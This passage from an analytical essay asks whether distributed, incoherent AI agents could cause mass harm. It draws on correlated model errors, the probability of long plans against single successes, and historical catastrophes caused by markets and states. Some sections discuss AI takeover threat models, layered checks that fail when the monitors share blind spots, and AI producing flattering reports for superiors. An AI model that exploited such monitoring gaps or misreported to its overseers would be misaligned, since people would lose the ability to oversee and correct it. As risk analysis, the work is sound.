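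Multiple-choice tests give a cleaner comparison. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. Some of the excess may come from wrong answers that would tempt anybody. More worryingly, more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes will be less likely to cancel out.

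*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is. It recommends checking how the models behave and whether that behavior predicts the failures in question.

The firms that choose the models also have little reason to avoid this. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everybody worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because failures become correlated. Correlation isn't inevitable, however, as the paper also cites research showing that many tasks allow many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A firm with an incentive to do so could mix such models without losing accuracy.

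### Twenty steps or one success

Some harms need only one successful attempt, so they do not depend on an average or a total. Incoherence affects these harms very differently from harms that need a long plan.

The argument that disorder cancels out greater power is most convincing for long plans in which every step must succeed. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a twenty-step plan 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 60% per step, its chance falls to about 0.004%, or one in 27,000, which is over 3,000 times lower.

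A harm may require only one successful attempt. If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, a million independent attempts would produce ten successes on average, and the chance of at least one would be above 99.99%. The agents would not need to share a goal, know about each other, or be competent.

A plan that is very unlikely to work in one attempt can also succeed through a large number of attempts. If a million independent agents each try the twenty-step plan with a 60% chance of success at each step, about 37 of them will complete it. However, the average attempt would fail after two or three steps, so people would have nearly a million failures to learn from and would presumably respond long before the millionth attempt. Repetition is only dangerous in this way if failed attempts take few resources and are hard to see, or if the attempts happen faster than people can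 react.

Retrying has an even larger effect. If someone can tell when a step has failed and can try each step up to three times, a success rate of 60% per attempt becomes 94% per step, and the chance of completing all twenty steps rises from 0.004% to about 27%. Even if the AI can't keep track of its own progress, a determined person can supply the goal, check the work and ask again, so incoherence protects people much less from misuse than from an AI acting alone.

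Correlation has the opposite effect here from the one it had at the warehouse. Suppose that a million copies share one model, and that the one in 100,000 chance is the chance that this model has a flaw which makes every attempt succeed. The chance of any success is then still one in 100,000, but if one attempt succeeds, all million do. Compared with shared errors, independent errors make the total steadier but make at least one freak success more likely. So whether more variety among agents makes people safer depends on which harm we are worried about.

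Several of the catastrophes below come from Sohl-Dickstein's list of existential risks. Sorting the cases into patterns is a matter of judgement, and some fit more than one.

| Catastrophe | What it requires | Does incoherence protect people? |
|---|---|---|
| AI seizes power while people resist | A long plan | Yes, unless one coherent faction is strong enough alone |
| A state uses AI to keep everybody compliant for ever | A long plan that never lapses | Yes, if the AI is too unreliable to enforce it |
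| Terrorists use AI to make a weapon of mass destruction | A shorter plan, then one success | Only a little, because people supply the persistence |
| A false alarm from an automated system starts a nuclear war | One error at the wrong time | No, and erratic systems make it more likely |
| AI-run power and water systems fail together | One fault in many places | Only if the systems have different faults |
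| AIs outcompete people at all paid work | Many small effects in the same direction | No, since no AI has to intend the result |

The reassuring argument works well for the first two rows but poorly for the nuclear false alarm. People have already built the weapons and the procedures for launching them, so a mistake by the AI could lead to disaster without the AI being coherent.

### What defenders gain from scale

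A million attempts sounds alarming partly because the calculation assumes that defences stay fixed. Defenders can use AI too, and very efficiently. Suppose a million attempts a year would produce ten successes, and defenders add an independent check that stops 90% of whatever reaches it. One check reduces the expected number of successes to one, two reduce it to 0.1, and three to 0.01, which is about a 1% chance of any success in the year. If the number of attempts then grows tenfold, a fourth check restores the old level of safety, so attackers need ten times as many attempts to offset each added check.

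This depends on the checks failing for different reasons. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* notes that layered defences rely on this assumption and that similar agents may not oversee one another effectively. If three checks run on models with the same blind spot, an attempt that passes one passes all three, so the extra layers add very little. The evidence on correlated errors is therefore at least as worrying for defence as it is for ordinary mistakes.

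Many harms are also limited in size. An ordering agent can lose no more than its budget, and a bad repair to one bridge leaves other bridges standing. How far the damage spreads depends on whether one failure sets off others. If each failure causes *r* further failures on average, and *r* is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) failures in all, which is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. Once *r* reaches 1, the average has no limit, and the damage can keep growing until something runs out or somebody intervenes. Contagious pathogens and bank runs can pass this threshold. Most of the mistakes that AI agents make are probably more like ordering unwanted soap, which can't set off failures in this way.

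Judging how dangerous a particular system is requires facts beyond its coherence score. For example, AI agents might set the chemical doses for the water supplies of 1,000 cities, with one agent per city making a decision every hour. If one decision in ten million poisoned a city, the failure rate would be far too low for ordinary testing to reveal. But the agents would make 8.76 million decisions a year, so they would poison a city nearly once a year on average.

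If the agents' errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one city's water is poisoned in any given year. Each accident stays within one city, and engineers can investigate it and fix the systems in the other cities. If the agents all run the same software and always fail in the same hour, the expected number of poisoned cities per year is the same, but all 1,000 cities fail at once, about once every 1,100 years on average. Whether that causes mass death depends on how fast the poison acts, whether anybody tests the water by another method, and whether the staff still know how to run the plants by hand.

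## What harm have markets, bureaucracies and empires done without a single goal?

Large groups of people have killed millions while their members wanted different things. Four well-studied examples are the market in enslaved Africans, the bureaucracy that took grain from Chinese villages during the famine of 1959–61, the East India Company in Bengal, and the Nazi state.

In some cases, fragmentation may have caused the harm that markets, bureaucracies and empires did, and a more unified group would have done less harm. In others, fragmentation may only have stopped people from preventing harm that had another cause. A group can also look fragmented even though its members share an aim. The history of such a group is not evidence against the view that catastrophe requires a common goal.

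We also can't infer from four cases how often fragmented groups cause disasters. Most markets and ministries never kill people on this scale. The cases can show only that such disasters are possible and what these four required.

### The Atlantic slave trade

Between 1500 and 1866, slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound across the Atlantic. Misevich, Domingues and colleagues (2017), who helped build a database of the voyages, write that the trade involved almost every Atlantic port, including Copenhagen, Cape Town, Boston and Buenos Aires. Until 1820, four enslaved Africans crossed the ocean for every European.

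Nobody was in charge of the Atlantic slave trade. Planters in the Americas wanted workers, European and American merchants wanted profit, African rulers and traders wanted cloth, guns and other goods in exchange for captives, and governments wanted revenue and rich colonies. Many of these people were rivals, and their countries were often at war, but prices coordinated them. When planters bought more captives, the price rose, and it became profitable to send out more ships and to raid further inland. People could respond to the price without understanding the rest of the trade, such as how sugar was grown or what wars were being fought in West Africa.

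The SlaveVoyages database covers about 36,000 slave-trading voyages. Researchers estimate from these records that 12.52 million captives left Africa and about 10.7 million arrived, mostly in the Americas. Most of the 1.8 million who did not arrive died at sea. At an average of 304 captives per departing ship, the trade would have taken about 41,190 voyages, so the surviving records cover at most 87% of them.

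These figures are fairly reliable for events this old. The full death toll is much less certain, because it also includes people who died in the raids, on the march to the coast and on the plantations. The trade peaked in 1792, when traders embarked about 115,000 people, according to *Mapping the Slave Trade*, an article on the public history site Not Even Past. That would fill more than one average ship every day of the year.

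Competition probably made the slave trade larger. The Royal African Company at first held a legal monopoly on the English trade, which grew quickly after Parliament opened it to other merchants in 1698. Demand for sugar was also rising, so competition does not explain all of the growth. But because merchants competed, one who quit for moral reasons would mostly have left more business for his rivals.

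Each voyage in the Atlantic slave trade was an atrocity, and everyone on board could see it, so the trade was not a case of harmless acts adding up to a disaster nobody foresaw. The participants also relied on governments as well as prices. Colonial law treated captives and their children as property, courts enforced contracts to buy and sell them, and navies protected the ships. The traders had no common plan for the Atlantic world, but they agreed that they could enslave people, and the market could not have worked without that agreement.

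Ending the Atlantic slave trade took decades of pressure. Enslaved people revolted, most successfully in what became Haiti, and campaigners turned British opinion against the trade. Britain banned it in 1807, and the United States banned the import of captives from 1808. Britain had been one of the largest carriers, but the market survived without it. Traders under other flags continued for almost sixty years, even though the British navy seized some of their ships, because the remaining planters would still pay whoever supplied them.

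### False harvests in China

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China very quickly, partly by merging farms into communes and using their grain to feed the cities and pay for foreign machinery. Mass death was not part of the plan, but a famine followed, beginning in the winter of 1959–60 and lasting until 1961. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths in the countryside. Estimates vary this much partly because historians have to compare incomplete death records with the number of people who would have died in normal years.

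Central planners wanted grain, while local officials wanted promotion, or at least to avoid accusations of disloyalty. In 1958 many of them greatly overstated their harvests. An official who told the truth would have looked like a failure beside a neighbour who lied. Some peasants hid grain so that they could eat, and when officials found a hidden store, they could take it as proof that other peasants were lying about being hungry.

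Officials had a reason to exaggerate and almost none to understate, so adding up thousands of reports gave the planners a national total that was far too high. Many of the errors would have cancelled out if the reports had only lost accuracy on the way up, like the messages in Williamson's hierarchies.

Meng and colleagues found that the countryside kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine if everyone had received a similar share. They also found that death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person, but only in the famine years. They attribute this to how the state procured grain. Procurement was *progressive*, meaning the state took a larger share of the expected harvest from more productive regions. It was also *inflexible*, because the state based the amounts on expected harvests and could not adjust them to the actual ones.

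A simplified calculation shows how this can starve the regions that grow the most. Suppose the state expects a region to grow *y* kilograms of grain per person and takes everything above 220 kilograms. If the actual harvest is 15% smaller than expected, the amount left per person is

0.85*y* − (*y* − 220) = 220 − 0.15*y*.

The larger the expected harvest, the less grain remains. The figures below are invented, and the two regions have equal populations.

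| Grain per person | Less productive region | More productive region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 240 kg | 400 kg |
| State procurement | 20 kg | 180 kg |
| Actual harvest | 204 kg | 340 kg |
| Left to eat | 184 kg | 160 kg |

If people need 170 kilograms to survive, the more productive region starves, even though the average amount left, 172 kilograms, would have been just enough for everyone.

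In this example, a bad harvest is enough to cause harm even if nobody lies, provided the state can't change its demands in time. False reports would make matters worse by raising the expected harvest, but honest reports would not help if they arrived too late. An earlier version of the paper by Meng and colleagues emphasized how hard it was for the government to collect and respond to new information after production fell.

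So central control contributed to the famine. Each region in the example would have had enough to eat if it had kept its own harvest, though the cities would then have gone hungry. The power to take grain was highly organised, even though knowledge was scattered among villages. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar views, which gave officials even more reason to keep quiet about shortages.

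A centralised state could at least reverse its own policy. Its leaders had not wanted the famine, and they ended it by taking less food from the peasants. They also imported grain and let peasants farm private plots again, but they did all this only after millions of people had died.

### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company was a London trading firm with its own army. In 1765 it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, but it left much of the governing to officials of the nawab, Bengal's Indian ruler. The Company therefore held most of the money and military power without accepting responsibility for the population.

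The Company's own people also had different goals. Shareholders in London wanted dividends. Many employees in Bengal wanted to make a fortune in private trade and go home. Indian tax collectors wanted to keep their positions by delivering the sums the Company expected.

Then the rains failed. According to CHISE's *Great Bengal famine of 1770*, an online encyclopedia entry, Company officers ignored alarming reports of distress in September 1769. People were starving by early 1770 and dying in large numbers by the middle of the year, but the Company kept collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the Company's directors that net revenue had been higher in 1771 than in 1768, even though he thought at least a third of the inhabitants had died.

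Modern accounts usually put the death toll of the Bengal famine at about ten million. The Environment & Society Portal, an online resource on environmental history, says "as many as" ten million people died, and Borah's *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70* calls it the deadliest famine in Indian history. But a report that reached London by ship, reproduced by CHISE, put the toll at about two million. That report was months old when it arrived and may have missed many deaths.

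Neither number comes from a count, because Bengal had no census at the time. Any estimate depends on guesses about the population and the share who died. A third of 30 million people would give ten million deaths, while a quarter of 20 million would give five million. History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*, an article about Bengal's later famine of 1943–4, describes the earlier one as "massive but poorly documented".

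Writers also disagree about how much of it was the Company's fault. History Ireland reports that people in India and Bangladesh blame the famine on the Company's greed, whereas the Environment & Society Portal lists drought and bad harvests alongside British economic and administrative policies. The Company did not cause the drought, but in a year when food was expensive, it took money that people could have spent on rice, which must have made the famine worse.

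To say how much worse, we would need to know how many people would have died under a government that cut taxes and brought in food. Borah notes that Bengal had been one of the richest regions in the world, but that doesn't by itself show that a competent government could have prevented most of the deaths, because a rich region can contain millions of people with no savings.

The main effect of the divided government was that nobody with enough money to organise relief also had a clear duty to do so, though the division did not create the shortage itself. The Company's shareholders, employees and tax collectors had conflicting interests, but all of them gained from keeping revenue high, at least for a while. None of them gained from the deaths, which left fewer farmers to pay taxes.

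Good rain brought a good harvest later in 1770 and the famine eased, although more shortages followed in later years. The Company was in serious financial trouble by 1772, and Borah argues that the famine contributed to that year's wider financial crisis. Parliament lent the Company money and began to regulate it in 1773. London had to deal with the disaster once it became a financial problem, more than two years after people in Bengal had begun to starve.

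### Rival agencies in the Nazi state

Nazi Germany had a dictator, an ideology and an enormous police apparatus, but some German historians of the post-war generation, including Hans Mommsen and Martin Broszat, found a great deal of disorder behind its image of total control. Mommsen (2009), in *Changing Historical Perspectives on the Nazi Dictatorship*, writes that the regime's "antagonistic political structure" produced an accelerating "cumulative radicalisation". Kershaw (1995), in *The concept of “cumulative radicalisation”*, explains that Mommsen's term describes how forces inside the regime constantly pushed each other into more extreme measures, in a process that became harder and harder to deflect.

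Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, describes how Hitler avoided the ordinary work of government. He disliked reading files and rarely wrote anything down. His ministers had stopped meeting as a cabinet by early 1938. In October of that year Hans Lammers, the official who connected Hitler with the ministries, had to beg for an appointment because urgent business had been piling up for nearly seven weeks. Hitler kept creating special authorities that answered only to him and overlapped with the ministries and the Nazi Party's own offices. Kershaw doesn't think Hitler did this as a strategy to divide his subordinates.

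Kershaw used a routine 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the food ministry, to explain how a government like this could carry out a policy. Willikens told his audience Hitler could hardly order everything he wanted from above, so they had a duty to "work towards the Führer" without waiting for instructions. He said people who judged Hitler's wishes correctly could expect legal approval for their actions afterwards.

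In Kershaw's account, Hitler would state a violent but vague aim, and officials in several agencies would offer their own ways to achieve it. A proposal might fail because the timing was bad or it was likely to backfire, but Hitler's authority more or less guaranteed approval for the rest, however inhumane. Success brought power and money, so each agency had a reason to go further than its rivals.

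Kershaw gives an example from the parts of Poland that Germany annexed in 1939. Hitler said he asked only that the regional party leaders there be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, competed to achieve this fastest.

Greiser recommended to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, that 100,000 Jews in his region be killed, which began the "final solution" there. In May 1942 he also proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials objected that the killings would be hard to keep secret, might cause unrest and would help foreign propaganda, and they wanted to consult Hitler. Greiser answered that he saw no need to ask Hitler again.

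Many people helped the Nazi regime without caring much about its ideology. Kershaw mentions citizens who denounced neighbours to the secret police to settle scores, and small businessmen who destroyed competitors by questioning their "Aryan" descent. Industrialists wanted forced labour, and generals wanted a modern army. These motives differed and sometimes conflicted, but the people who acted on them still helped make Hitler's aims achievable.

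Hitler was essential to this arrangement even when he gave no orders. Kershaw describes him as a unifier, who gave rival groups a cause vague enough for all of them to support; an activator, who inspired officials and professionals to act on their own initiative; and an enabler, who gave them permission. When doctors and officials needed written authority to kill mentally ill and disabled people, Hitler refused to issue a law and instead gave them a few lines on his private notepaper. They had killed more than 70,000 people by mid-1941.

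The Nazi regime and its collaborators murdered between five and six million Jews, by historians' estimates, and killed millions of other civilians and prisoners of war.

### Were Hitler's aims decisive?

Historians have argued for decades about how much of this the regime's structure explains. Bessel (2003), in *Functionalists vs. Intentionalists*, traces the names of the two sides to the historian Tim Mason. *Functionalists* concentrated on how the regime made decisions and on the pressures within its institutions. *Intentionalists* explained its actions by its leaders' ideology and stated intentions, especially Hitler's.

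Klaus Hildebrand, one of the best-known intentionalists, accepted that the government was chaotic, but argued that the chaos increased Hitler's authority and that Hitler's racial beliefs were fundamental to the genocide. This is a good reply to the view that competition between agencies explains everything. Competition can explain why officials went further than their orders required, but not why they went further in persecuting Jews, since under a leader who wanted better roads, ambitious officials would presumably have competed to build roads.

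The two sides also disagreed about when and how mass murder became policy. On 31 July 1941 Hermann Göring authorised Reinhard Heydrich, a senior SS leader, to prepare a "total solution" of what the Nazis called the Jewish question. Broszat did not think this meant a decision to kill the Jews of Europe. In his view, the regime started a huge resettlement programme without being clear about the consequences, and the killing began as local improvisation, so the drive to total murder came largely from below. *A Reply to Martin Broszat Regarding the Origins of the Final Solution* argues that Hitler had ordered an extermination plan that summer and approved its basic outline in October or November, which would mean that much of the apparent improvisation took place after the central decision.

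The dispute was also moral. In 1976 the historian Karl Dietrich Bracher accused some of his colleagues of trivialising Nazism by avoiding the question of guilt. Mason thought that intentionalists were good at condemning the regime but hardly explained it. Both criticisms have some force. A structural explanation can make it sound as if nobody chose to murder anyone, though Greiser did. But Greiser's guilt does not explain why the government gave men like him so much freedom.

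Few historians now take a purely functionalist or purely intentionalist position. Browning (2010), in *From “Ethnic Cleansing” to Genocide to the “Final Solution”*, calls the old alternatives too polarised, and Bessel thinks that most serious historians of the regime are to some extent both. Mommsen himself said in the Yad Vashem interview *Prof. Hans Mommsen* that the distinction had lost much of its relevance.

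Recent accounts treat Hitler's beliefs as central without assuming that he had a detailed plan from the start. In *Hitler, Antisemitism, and the Final Solution*, Browning (2023) argues that antisemitism and a view of history as racial struggle were central to Hitler's outlook. First Things' review of Browning's earlier work, *The Origins of the Final Solution*, reports general agreement that the genocide developed in stages. History Today's *Hitler's inevitable decision?* distinguishes Hitler's conviction that the Jews had to disappear from a plan to murder them all, which leaves open the possibility that he learned from experience that killing was easier than deportation.

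*Hitler's Role in the “Final Solution”* also describes how, before the war, the regime's leaders and its local activists pushed each other toward more radical anti-Jewish policy. The pogrom of November 1938 seems to fit this description. By Kershaw's account, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, instigated it with Hitler's approval, and afterwards Heydrich gained effective central control of anti-Jewish policy. In this case, competition and local violence led to more coordination.

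The *Cambridge History of the Holocaust* (2025), a four-volume survey, also combines the two views. In its *General Editor's Introduction*, Roseman writes that the genocide drew on many institutions, regional elites and local participants, and that even low-ranking perpetrators had considerable freedom to decide for themselves. He also reports little dispute among scholars that the Nazis saw Jews as an enemy unlike any other, and that the campaign against them took priority over every other racial campaign.

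Of the four cases, the Nazi state is therefore the weakest evidence against the view that catastrophe requires a shared aim. Its agencies fought over who would carry out the persecution and how far it should go, but they did not pursue opposing goals. Fragmentation seems to have made the regime more radical and removed people who might have restrained it, but it did not create the hatred of Jews.

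The state remained capable despite this disorder. In *Initiating the Final Solution*, Browning (2005) counts the use of a modern state's administrative and technological capacities among the things that distinguished the Final Solution from other genocides. In the terms used earlier, the regime had low relative coherence, because its agencies wasted effort on their rivalries, but high absolute coherence, because it could still direct enormous resources toward killing the Jews of an entire continent.

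A more orderly dictatorship would not necessarily have been less deadly. Kershaw contrasts Hitler with Stalin, who sent out a constant stream of directives, chaired the important committees and tried to concentrate every decision at the top. Stalin's rule was also extraordinarily brutal, but his government could set limited goals and retreat from some of its radical policies, and the Soviet system outlived him. Kershaw doubts that the Nazi regime could ever have settled down in this way, and the comparison suggests that disorder affects a regime's ability to stop more than its ability to kill.

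An unstable system can do almost all of its damage before it collapses. Kershaw also thinks that the Nazi system was bound to destroy itself, and that it had effectively lost its gamble for world power by the end of 1941. But the war continued for another three and a half years, until Allied armies defeated Germany, and most of the Jews whom the regime murdered died during that time.

### Shared incentives without a shared plan

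Great harm does not require a single plan. The two famines are the clearest evidence, because the people whose decisions made them worse did not want mass death and in many ways were hurt by it. The slave trade is also good evidence, because although its participants intended to enslave particular people, nobody had to decide that 12.5 million Africans should cross the Atlantic.

In each of the four groups, though, an incentive pushed many people in the same direction. Slave merchants made money by selling captives, Chinese officials gained by reporting and delivering more grain, the Company's people gained from Bengal's revenue, and Nazi officials gained by anticipating Hitler's wishes. The effects added up, like the small excess in each of the wholesaler's soap orders. If half the agents in a swarm try to raise a price and half try to lower it, their effects cancel out, and these histories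 give no reason to expect comparable harm.

The people involved were also good at pursuing their own goals. A slave merchant could finance a voyage lasting many months, hire a crew and try again if the ship sank. Grain collectors searched for food that peasants had hidden. If these people had forgotten what they were doing every few days, as some AI agents do on long tasks, they could not have caused disasters on this scale. The cases therefore support the conclusion that competent people with limited aims can cause a catastrophe when the same incentive keeps rewarding harmful acts. They don't show that disorder alone is dangerous. Whether the conclusion applies to AI agents depends on how closely they resemble these people.

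Every case also involved some central power. China and Germany had dictators, the East India Company had directors and an army, and even the slave trade depended on states to enforce its property rights. A catastrophe of this size without such power would be hard to find, partly because groups this large have usually lived under states. History is therefore a poor test of whether a completely decentralised system could do as much damage.

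More unity would have helped in some of these cases and not in others. If Bengal's government had had both the tax revenue and a duty to feed people, it might have saved many lives. If governments had agreed to ban the slave trade together, they could have ended it sooner than Britain did by chasing other countries' ships. But Chinese villages would have been better off if the state had been less able to take their grain, and greater unity among Nazi officials might only have reduced their disputes over who was in charge.

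## How far does the comparison with human collectives hold for AI?

Historically, groups of people with no common goal have caused catastrophes. A distributed AI system might also lack a common goal, and it might be more powerful than any of those groups. By analogy, its lack of a common goal would not guarantee that it is safe.

This conclusion is only about what could happen, but even that follows only if AI agents resemble the people in those cases, who were competent and whose incentives kept rewarding harmful acts.

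### Corporations and governments

The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) takes the standard argument that AI threatens human existence and replaces AI with corporations. Corporations pursue goals that are not quite humanity's, and they can do far more than any individual. If the argument were sound, we should expect corporations to take control of the future. Few people expect this, so Grace concluded that the argument proves too much.

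She mentioned three possible replies: corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat; they are not smart enough; and they are not coherent enough. If incoherence is what has kept corporations from destroying the world, it might do the same for AI. But every corporation has consisted of people of roughly ordinary intelligence, so we can't tell whether incoherence alone would have been enough. A distributed AI system could be incoherent but much smarter, and have no humans in it to rein it in.

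*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to Grace's choice of examples. Governments, the most powerful human organisations, have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some corporations might have kept such weapons too if governments had allowed it. The reply argues that if people on another Earth, who had never formed a group larger than a family, asked us whether large organisations are dangerous, it would be a mistake to tell them only about corporations.

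It would also be a mistake to cite only the slave trade and the Bengal famine. Historians study these because they were disasters, so they are as unrepresentative as a sample of well-behaved companies. The reply is appropriately cautious about this and concludes that the record of governments might either support or undermine the standard argument.

The claim that distributed AI might be more powerful than past collectives also needs support. Grace points out that the AI systems' power depends on how much thinking they do in total, and how much of it serves their own ends. They probably couldn't take over the world if together they were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but they probably could if they matched a million human civilisations. She adds that power also comes from money, allies and trust, which AI systems might lack. But this matters less if they act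 on somebody else's authority, as the wholesaler's agents do when they spend the firm's money while owning nothing themselves.

### Where would the goals come from?

A slave merchant who lost a ship might buy another because he still wanted to be rich. An AI agent that loses track of its instructions might stop, or start doing something unrelated. If AI agents have no strong goals of their own, a crowd of them would be less persistent than a crowd of merchants, and the analogy would be weaker.

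But agents can also get their goals from people. The wholesaler can tell its pricing agents to increase profit, restart any that stop pursuing that goal, and make more copies of the ones that earn the most. The agents then behave as if they wanted profit, because the firm wants it. Profit motivates the owner, much as the price of captives motivated merchants who never sailed.

People may also show less restraint when they pass a task to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machine agents on tasks where cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine precisely what to do. Cheating in an experiment is far less serious than atrocity, but Hitler's vague aims also let him get results without ordering each one. AI agents' lack of strong goals is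 therefore more reassuring when they act on their own than when organisations deploy and supervise them.

### Systems that need people

Other differences strengthen the analogy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on human participation. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. States need taxes, soldiers and a good deal of voluntary obedience, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. Past regimes could do terrible things, but they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

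A simple calculation shows how automation could weaken this limit. Suppose a ruler can raise revenue by 5% through a policy that ruins a tenth of the population. If all revenue comes from taxing people equally, the policy loses 10% to gain 5%, so even a selfish ruler should reject it. If people supply only 20% of revenue and automated industry supplies the rest, the policy loses 2% to gain 5%. In general, the policy pays whenever

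*g* > *hd*,

where *g* is the gain, *h* is the share of revenue that comes from people, and *d* is the fraction of them it ruins. As *h* approaches zero, almost any gain becomes large enough.

Human collectives have often done enormous harm even to people they depended on. The East India Company depended on Bengal's farmers for revenue and still taxed them through the famine. Planters depended on enslaved workers, but while the slave trade continued they could replace the dead by buying more captives. A collective that needs people in general may have little reason to keep particular people alive, but it does have a reason not to kill everyone, because armies need recruits and landlords need tenants.

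The nearest existing example of a state that needs its people less is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can become less responsive to the public. The comparison is imperfect because oil states still need officials and soldiers. Neglect of citizens is also not inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

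People would probably also resist becoming unnecessary. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the hypothesis for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. He says its proponents include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would counteract it. Workers who lose their incomes might strike, vote for restrictions or riot long before *h* gets near zero. This is a good reason to doubt that human participation will disappear smoothly, but it doesn't show that a system without human participation would be safe. Jedlička also thinks that some of the worst disruption may come from conflict over AI's expected arrival.

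### Speed and obedience

Human collectives grow slowly because training an official or an officer takes years. Kulveit and colleagues point out that anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system, and that the system can work without rest. The campaign against the slave trade took decades, and similar opposition might be too slow to stop a harm that spreads through software in a week. But not every harm would speed up. Crops would still take a season to grow, and a region with three months of stored food would not starve immediately.

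AI agents might also be more obedient than people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and police can let a government fall. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI officials would appeal to states partly because they would not take bribes, build up their own power or defy orders out of conviction, provided the state could control them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will want to replace human operators with AI that is faster and perhaps cheaper. It also claims that avoiding nuclear war in the past required human control. That is plausible but hard to establish, because no one can test how the Cold War would have gone with automatic launches.

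Developers can try to design AI agents that refuse some orders. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, discusses the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude. The constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This shows that AI agents need not be designed to obey every order, though it doesn't show how Claude would behave under pressure.

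Refusal would still work differently among copies. If 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 5% chance of refusing an order, at least one will almost certainly refuse, and others may follow. If 1,000 identical copies always make the same choice, there is a 95% chance that none refuse and a 5% chance that all do. A refusal by every copy would be much harder for a general to deal with than a few dissenting soldiers, but it is also much less likely.

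Replacing people with obedient machines would remove the protection of human refusal, but that protection often failed. Even the officials who objected to one of Greiser's proposed killings gave practical reasons, and plenty of people carried out the other killings in these histories.

### Markets, bureaucracies and models as social technologies

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that AI models belong in the same category as markets and bureaucracies, which is a stronger claim than an analogy. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, wrote that the Singularity, the predicted moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, had already happened in the industrial revolution. The revolution had created "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing", meaning modern markets and bureaucracies. He said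 these systems had a "drive" to expand, for want of a better word, since "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that each member of this category turns more information than any person could handle into a summary that people can use. Market prices do this for buyers and sellers, as they did in the slave trade. A large language model summarises an enormous body of human writing and lets people rearrange it. All such summaries leave things out, sometimes disastrously. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the instability building up in housing.

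Farrell and Shalizi are therefore sceptical about stories in which AI escapes its makers' control. They think people mistakenly attribute intentions to language models, as they often do to markets or nations. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, wrote that machine-learning systems will not overthrow us "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since he also calls these systems monstrous in some respects.

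In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi use China's famine as a warning about AI. If senior officials judged their subordinates by reports a language model wrote, the subordinates would learn to write documents that made those reports flattering. Statistical models are also least reliable in rare or new situations, and their output may give no sign of this. They add that a more coherent ideology may make it harder for a regime to see problems that don't fit the ideology. On their account, making a bureaucracy more coherent can make some disasters more likely.

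Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will give rulers perfect control. They quote Dean Ball, who became the primary drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, predicting that a manager could say "jump" and millions of agents would ask how high. They reply that officials spend much of their time weighing goals with no common measure, such as military and civilian needs in a war, and that more obedient staff would not settle these conflicts. They also note, citing research, that a state that punishes open dissent has few examples from which an AI could learn to predict unrest. If they are right, an automated state would be less powerful than Kulveit and colleagues fear, though it could still do great harm by mistake.

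The social-technology view is reassuring about machines that plan a takeover, but it still leaves a danger of mass harm, which comes mostly from the institutions that use the machines rather than from the machines' intentions. People have learned to manage some of these dangers, for example with deposit insurance and securities regulation, but Farrell and colleagues stress that such protections took sustained effort.

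Even the reassurance about takeover depends on what AI systems can do. Farrell and colleagues distinguished large models from agents that can act in a changing world, revise their beliefs and form new goals. In 2025 they thought AI was very far from having these abilities, but saw no reason in principle why it could not acquire them. An agent that places orders, checks what arrived and changes its next order already does more than the library catalogue to which they compared large models, whether or not it has goals of its own.

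They also say that social technologies would be useless without the people whose beliefs and values they organise. This was true of every earlier market. If software did most of the buying and selling, people might no longer be necessary in the same way, and the history of markets would be a less reliable guide.

### Three levels of harm

The analogy best supports the claim that an incoherent distributed AI could cause mass death. Human collectives have repeatedly caused mass death without a common plan, even though they needed people. An AI system could plausibly do it too if its agents were competent, had similar incentives, and controlled something people cannot live without, such as food.

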